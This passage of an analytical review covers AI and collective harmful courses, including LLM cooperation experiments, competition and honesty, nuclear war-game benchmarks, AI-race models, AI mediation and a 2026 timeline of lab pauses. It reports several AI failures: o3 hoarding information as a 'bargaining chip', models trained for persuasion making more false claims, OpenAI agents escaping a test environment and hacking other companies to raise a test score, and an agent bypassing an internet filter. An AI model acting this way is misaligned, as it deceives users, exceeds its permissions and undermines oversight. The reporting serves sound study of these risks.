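These players had a selfish reason to hold back, which Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces held by others to complete their tasks. Senders lost nothing by sharing a piece, since they kept a copy, and all ten were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A group whose members always asked for the pieces they needed, sent the pieces others asked for and submitted finished work immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

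Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, the researchers had software handle one half of the exchange. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When the software made the requests and o3 answered them, the group reached only 15%. In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading.

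The evidence of deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its performance fell to 17% when the software made requests automatically. The flood of requests may have changed its behaviour. The models' results were almost unrelated to their general ability (correlation 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

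Small changes to the rules helped a great deal. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's performance from 17% to about half of the maximum. The bonus should have been unnecessary, since the instructions already asked the players to help the group. Spelling out the best procedure doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

### Competition for customers and votes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after Alexander's essay, tested whether competition would make language models less honest. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote competing versions of sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers, who each chose the version they preferred.

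The researchers then trained the model on the winning texts. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the readers would say about each version. GPT-4o checked the texts for false or harmful content, and the table below gives the share it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Content flagged | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
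| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| False claims in election statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The models trained this way beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of direct contests. Nine of the ten rates of flagged content rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not specify the material.

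El and Zou emphasise relative changes in their abstract, but many of the absolute changes are small. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, for example, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand, and repeating the training might not give the same result. Llama's posts also became more popular while containing fewer false claims, so a model can gain readers without making more false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better.

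The researchers showed people pairs of Llama's sales texts to check that the simulated readers resembled real ones. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This suggests that the training made the texts more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can also protect users. It considers a doctor who consults AI advisers that favour different drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 4. The first adviser's company gains 3 if the doctor prescribes A and loses 3 if she prescribes B, so for that adviser the drugs are worth 9 and 1. The second adviser has the opposite bias, so for that adviser the drugs are worth 3 and 7. Neither adviser is aligned with the doctor, but their values average 6 and 4, the same as hers.

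Now suppose the doctor tries out both advisers and keeps the one that serves her patients better. If bad advice leads her to prescribe B, the first adviser gets 1, but it could win her over with honest advice and get 9. So the two advisers cannot both keep misleading her. The same reasoning works for any number of advisers if the user's interests are close to a weighted average of theirs, because whenever the user does worse than she could, at least one adviser would gain by helping her do better.

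The condition fails if the advisers share a bias. If both companies profit whenever a patient takes a drug, every average of their interests favours prescribing to people who don't need one. The doctor must also be able to tell which adviser serves her better, and the companies must not change their advisers after she chooses. Two other theorems cover a user who consults all the advisers each time, but they require extra assumptions about what she could learn from a perfect adviser.

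Using opinion surveys, Collina and colleagues found that a blend of several models' answers could match a person's views better than any single model did. This supports the condition about biases, but it doesn't show that real AI companies compete as the theorems require.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. El and Zou's readers saw only the texts and could not check them, so a false claim could win. In the other paper, the doctor knows how her patients would do with each adviser. Competition should therefore favour honesty when customers find out how things went, as they do when a translation program produces nonsense. It should protect customers less when they don't find out. Researchers could test this by repeating El and Zou's experiment with readers who learn the facts before they choose.

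### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes war games in which language models led two rival nuclear powers through a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from total surrender to nuclear attack. They also announced what they intended to do but could then act differently. The software occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

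No model made a concession or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

The rules may partly explain this. Every game had a winner, decided either by knockout or by comparing the two sides at the end, so a player who gave ground moved closer to losing. In some scenarios, backing down also risked driving away the country's allies. Continuing may therefore be a player's best way to win the game even when it would be disastrous for a real country.

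Deadlines changed the results substantially. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the exact percentages mean little, but a model that looks cautious in one scenario can evidently be aggressive in another.

Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. No people played his games. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models with national security experts in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'.

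*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a project by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions instead of the long game. Eight models gave about 380,000 responses to questions based on 151 scenarios. In 76 scenarios, a nuclear-armed country could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

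The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate most often, in 58%. Some models therefore often hold back when given that choice. But declining to escalate is not a concession, and because each scenario ended after one answer, the benchmark did not test whether a model would abandon a course it had already begun.

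The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. They shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

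### How well do the results carry over to real decisions?

The wording of a task can affect a model's response even when the substance stays the same. Jensen and colleagues mention a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A language model tends to write what fits the character and the story. Escalation fits a story about a nuclear crisis, and it also fits Barkett and colleagues' story about the executive with the stock options.

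People also respond to roles, as the players in the Panalba exercise did. Organisations give AI agents titles and targets too, so a result from a model given a role can still be informative, but it applies to similar roles rather than to the model in general. Barkett and colleagues could have separated the effect of past commitment from that of personal gain by running a version in which the executive's options depended on the whole company.

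It is hard to say whether AI would make matters worse, because there are few human results to compare with the models' results. The human figures for Staw's task date from 1976 and those for the common fund from 2006, and both were collected under somewhat different rules. The energy game and Payne's war games had no human control group. A model that overdraws a reserve in most runs might still do better than the officials it replaces.

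Many of the models, such as o1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small or are now old. Developers have since released much more capable models that might avoid some of these failures, but the results for o3 and o3-mini are a reason not to assume they will.

In most of the group experiments described here, all the players were copies of the same model. Copies are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and then no player can notice it. In a mixed group, models from different companies might correct each other's errors, or they might have more trouble agreeing.

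These experiments give organisations a reason to test AI agents in the groups and under the rules in which they will work. A company that tested o4-mini alone would have found that it readily withdrew money from losing divisions. If the result for equal pairs is right, two copies working together on a committee might have kept funding those divisions.

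## Is the race to build more capable AI itself such a course?

The companies that build AI agents also compete with each other, and some of their leaders think the companies are moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, yet Anthropic has continued to improve its Claude models.

Amodei sees no contradiction, because he objects to the speed of development, not to the technology. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make each model safe, not halting training. Others doubt that the danger is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says its author has been hearing the same warnings since 2019.

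Most of the harm people fear from the AI race has not happened, so judging whether the race is a harmful course requires a forecast. There is better evidence on whether the people in charge could slow down if they decided to.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could make AI developers careless. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

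A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the cut brings it ε·s·e/µ. The cut also costs it ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the cost balance at

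s = µ/(e·n)

and if this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Suppose it is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and could then expect s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it can expect s·(1 − e). The leader is therefore secure as long as its safety level is no higher than

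s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40%.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the model's formulas when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
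| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information generally make disaster more likely. Information adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than haste, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win. For example, when capability's relative importance (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When µ and e are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

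These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, that precautions always slow a team down, and that only the winner's precautions matter. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger its haste creates, and that teams cannot negotiate or decide not to build the AI. It can therefore explain why a race becomes dangerous, but it cannot show whether anyone should be racing.

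*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of development steps, so the finish can be near or far. When it is far, teams have time to respond to each other's carelessness, as the ten skippers could when they fished together every week. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, the finish may be near, and the threat of later retaliation would then do less to deter carelessness.

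*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it built up a risk of loss, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. In this experiment the risk fell on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm everyone else, so a selfish developer would have even less reason to be careful.

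### The record of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its own training.

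A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not promise to use those tools. SmarterX lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among more than 1,300 signatories. OpenAI supported the statement as a company, explaining that the world may need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

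On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* reports that one kind of training stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned run restarted on 28 August.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was now helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

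- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

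Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

Later that month OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

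The next day President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, and no layer limits how fast a company may build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

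Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and a "speed limit" that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay and that smaller-scale research continued.

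A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other tests.

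### What the pauses show

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic ordered training to stop or start later, and it did, so they effectively control their own schedules, at least for weeks at a time. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei thought this had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

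Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, among the risks it described to investors before listing its shares on 19 November. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in such a document has legal consequences. But Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends, and it released new models on 9 November.

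Pausing one activity may also change little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) published estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group predicts that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group also estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though it calls its waiting-period estimates highly uncertain. All these figures come from a model of events that have never happened. Still, a company can apparently control when it trains its models without having much control over when dangerous AI arrives.

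Nor does control of the calendar amount to control of the agents. OpenAI's August pause followed one escape, and its September pause followed another.

Control between companies looks much weaker. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down, just as the skipper who wanted the others to stay in port had every reason to promise restraint. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that most companies comply.

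OpenAI has begun to publish its progress in perplexity so that companies can agree on a measure. Under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, this would usually make the race more dangerous, because companies take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are. But the teams in their model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy also makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful as part of an agreement that limits them, and could increase the danger without one.

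### The case for continuing

Amodei argues that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He also thinks companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but in making this promise he doesn't specify a result that would change the company's mind. OpenAI's proposed thresholds come closer to setting a condition for stopping, because they would make further progress depend on specific safeguards.

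He also thinks a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Events since September give this view some support, as Altman backed access for independent evaluators and the accord included a request for external auditors.

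Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is the main problem, because Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to copy its precautions. He considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. If he is right, the race would not be safe even if more companies adopted them.

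Whether the fear of losing to China is justified depends on how Chinese companies make progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and copy methods that others have shown to work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

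Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk expects the loss to be smaller than the size of the limits suggests. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, a company that gives up half of its computing power falls back by less than a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with China and still stay ahead.

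People also disagree about how long a slowdown would have to last. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that an extra year or two would be enough to reduce the risk greatly. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

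### Which condition is in dispute?

Nobody in this argument denies that OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. People disagree about whether such incidents are warnings of something much worse, and so about whether those in authority have learned of a serious harm. Congress and the president have nominal control of the American part of the race, because they could enact a law that binds every American company. The accord suggests that Trump does not think the companies need to slow down.

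The companies' incentives are mixed. Like everyone else, their leaders would suffer in a disaster, but Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and investors expect growth. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning newspapers reported the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

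People disagree least about the need to act together. Anthropic and OpenAI both want rules that apply to every developer, just as all ten skippers would vote to ban the extra trip. Established companies can also gain from rules that burden newcomers, so their support doesn't prove that they fear the technology. Whether the United States could stop without too much risk depends mostly on China. ChinaTalk expects the American lead to survive a slowdown, while Lifland thinks safety requires a much longer slowdown than the lead allows.

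The disagreement about danger affects all of this. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, makes rivals more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than people expect.

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the risk. Two countries can each race or go slowly. Leading is worth 10 to a country and following is worth 4, but a disaster leaves both with 0. If both go slowly, each is equally likely to lead and the chance of disaster is 10%, so each can expect 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A country that races alone is certain to lead.

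| Chance of disaster if one races | If both race | Payoff from racing alone | From going slowly while the other races | If both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 7.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 50% | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | assurance game |
| 40% | 70% | 6.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | each does better by going slowly |

In the first case, an agreement needs penalties, because each country would gain by cheating. In the second, each country only needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back. In the third, a country should slow down even if its rival doesn't. Only the danger differs between the cases, since the countries' goals and rivalry stay the same. Governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which case they are in, and one may demand inspections and penalties while the other thinks a promise is enough.

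## Can AI help people leave a harmful course?

Two governments that disagree about the danger of an AI race could use AI systems to estimate the danger, look for terms both would accept, or check that neither is cheating. People have proposed similar uses for many other harmful courses. Those in authority could learn about the harm through forecasting and monitoring, while mediation and verification could help people act together. By making bargaining easier, AI could also let the people who suffer from a course pay those who profit from it to stop. The payments would change both what those who profit gain by stopping and whether they can afford to stop.

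### Earlier warnings

Language models have become good at predicting events. ForecastBench, a test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that if the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

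Such forecasts cost very little, so an agency could ask every week how likely a programme is to miss its targets. A model could also read inspectors' original reports, which would have helped the river town's councillors, who saw only a yearly average. But inspectors may write their reports differently if they know a model will read them.

Questions used to test forecasting usually have a clear answer within months. A government deciding whether to end a programme needs to know what will happen over many years if it stops and if it continues. It will see only one of these outcomes, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. If people act on a correct warning and the harm never comes, the warning can look mistaken afterwards.

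The main objection is that people in authority often already knew about the harm. Canada's fisheries department had its scientists' new estimate in 1989, and McNamara told Kennedy that the next step in Vietnam would probably fail. A better warning may achieve little by itself. The United Nations Environment Programme uses satellites and machine learning to find large methane leaks and alerts the governments and companies responsible. Fixing a leak is often cheap, since the operator can sell the gas it saves. Yet only about 1% of the alerts got a substantive response in 2024, and a year later the figure was still only about 12%.

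An earlier warning can still make stopping less disruptive if someone acts on it. If Canadian scientists had found their error in the early 1980s, the government could probably have met its own target with a smaller cut in the catch, and fewer fish plants would have closed at once.

### The Habermas Machine

People who know about a harm may still disagree about what to do. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested messages to people arguing about politics online. The assistant improved the conversations and made participants more willing to let opponents speak, but it did not change their positions on policy.

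Google DeepMind researchers built a language-model mediator, the Habermas Machine, to help groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

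Groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a short opinion in private. One model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used the predictions to simulate an election. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to revise the statement, and the members ranked the new versions.

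To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the others preferred. Participants chose the system's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The mediators had instructions but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system is better than an experienced mediator.

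The groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. Much of this effect may come from the procedure rather than the AI, because groups that preferred their human mediator's statement seemed to converge in a similar way. The system's revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, at about 36%, while people in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average.

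Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Nobody in these experiments had to give up a job or pay a tax because of the statement, which makes agreement easier than it would be in a fishing town that needs a smaller quota. The system also did not check facts, so its statements could repeat a group's errors.

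Agreement may also be the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic named Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. It also cites critics who think such tools treat political conflicts as technical problems. For example, a mining company and the people living downstream might both endorse a statement that would leave arsenic in the river.

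Nobody has shown that the method works for a whole town. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the statements in stages so that residents can inspect every step. They warn that a system seeking approval from a very large group could produce a short, bland statement. It might also attribute opinions to people who never expressed them, and a summary of 1,000 contributions would be hard to check.

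Residents would still have to read and write a lot. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This saves time, but residents who never hear the other side have no occasion to change their minds, and such changes were part of why the groups in the earlier experiments converged. Many people may also choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

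### A language model in the meeting

The Habermas Machine's users never spoke to each other, but in newer experiments a language model joins a live discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each person had information that the other two lacked and that pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew to find the best one. The model, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

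Without the model, 15 of 46 groups chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did, both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. Members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate when the model wrote to the whole group, compared with 1.7 without it. Private messages had no clear effect on this number.

Some of the improvement may have come from members agreeing more easily. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a single holdout made it a failure. The model made unanimous votes much more common.

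The result is still encouraging for committees in which each member knows part of the bad news, as is an earlier experiment with 1,475 people. In that experiment, a language model got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members (Alsobay and Rothschild, 2025, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*). But sharing more information does not guarantee a better decision.

Córdova and colleagues' participants all had the same goal, since they earned a bonus only if everyone chose the best candidate, but people on a harmful course often want different things. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by asking 879 people to help divide a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes, and groups that agreed more had more influence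 over where the money went.

The larger of the two studies compared discussions with and without a model. The model did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. They most often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was as unequal with the model as without it. An exploratory analysis found that the model shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the model shifted these shares.

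Five minutes may be too short for a mediator to achieve much, so a longer discussion might have brought more agreement. The shift in allocations is harder to dismiss. If thousands of councils used the same model, it could move many budgets slightly in the same direction without any council noticing. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes one possible safeguard, a facilitator that follows a written rulebook and states which rules it has applied. In two studies with 894 adults, participants' opinions moved only 0.15 points on a five-point scale towards the proposals under discussion. Outsiders could check such a rulebook, but they would also have to check whether the model followed it.

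A simpler tool might do more for people who already agree but are afraid to speak first. For the seven river-town councillors who wanted to close the plant, software could collect secret promises to support closure if at least four others do, and publish the names only once five have signed up. The councillors would have to trust it to keep the names secret until then. The tool hardly needs AI, although a language model might help find a motion that five people would sign. The tool would fail in the ten boats' original bay, where breaking a promise is profitable.

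### Paying a plant to stop

Sometimes the people who suffer from a course lose more than those responsible gain. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap enough, the two sides could then make a deal that left both better off. Suppose that a plant harms 1,000 households by $30 each and could stop for $20,000. The total harm is $30,000, so there is room for a deal. If finding each household, agreeing terms and collecting its payment costs $15, the result is

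30,000 − 20,000 − 15,000 = −5,000

and the deal fails. If AI agents cut that cost to $1 per household, it becomes

30,000 − 20,000 − 1,000 = 9,000

which the households and the plant can share. Any bargaining cost below $10 per household leaves something.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make this kind of work much cheaper by learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance at very little extra cost. Obadia (2026), writing for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines agents that faithfully represent people and negotiate for them. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, goes further. It describes the agents of 10,000 residents joining forces against a polluting factory and claims that they "solve the collective action problem instantly".

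That claim is mistaken because lowering the cost of bargaining doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. If we ignore the $1 and split the $20,000 equally among the households that report harm, each pays $20 to avoid $30 of harm when all 1,000 report it. If one household's agent reports no harm, that household pays nothing, the other 999 each pay about two cents more, and the plant still stops. Every household has the same reason to understate its harm. As more of them do, the others pay more, until 667 remain and each pays almost $30. If one more leaves, each remaining household's share exceeds its harm and the deal collapses. An agent that faithfully serves its household should understate the harm, so making agents more faithful doesn't help.

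The households could instead agree to pay only if all of them do. Nobody could then enjoy the clean air without paying, but any household could block the deal, either by accident or to demand better terms. Even if each household is 99.9% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 sign is only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a more general result. When only the people affected know how much they are harmed, and anyone may refuse to take part, the chance of such a deal can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even if the deal would benefit the group as a whole. The result does not depend on bargaining being expensive.

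Krier recognises part of this problem. In another of his examples, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, and some demand absurd prices. He suggests that homeowners tell a shared program the lowest price they would accept, and that the program make the developer a single offer. Homeowners who repeatedly ask for too much would pay a tax on the amount they claim, and a group that blocked a project would compensate everyone who lost out as a result. These rules could discourage exaggeration. He hopes such institutions can be voluntary, but a homeowner who expects to profit from holding out would have no reason to join one that charges her for it.

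A town that can compel its residents to pay can more simply propose a tax of $20 per household and use the money to pay the plant to stop. Each of the 1,000 households would gain $10 overall, so all of them should vote for the tax, and none could avoid paying by understating its harm. AI could still help estimate the harm and the cost of stopping, since the plant has a reason to exaggerate that cost and claim that it needs $29,000. Paying the plant might also lead other companies to start polluting in the hope that the town will pay them to stop.

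Compensation helped end harmful practices under the fur seal treaty and the ozone fund, but the parties were governments, which could tax their citizens to pay for it. The amount people offer also depends on what they can afford, so a poor family with an asthmatic child may offer less for clean air than a rich family that mildly dislikes smoke. Krier would therefore settle some questions by giving each person an equal vote.

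### Checking that people keep their word

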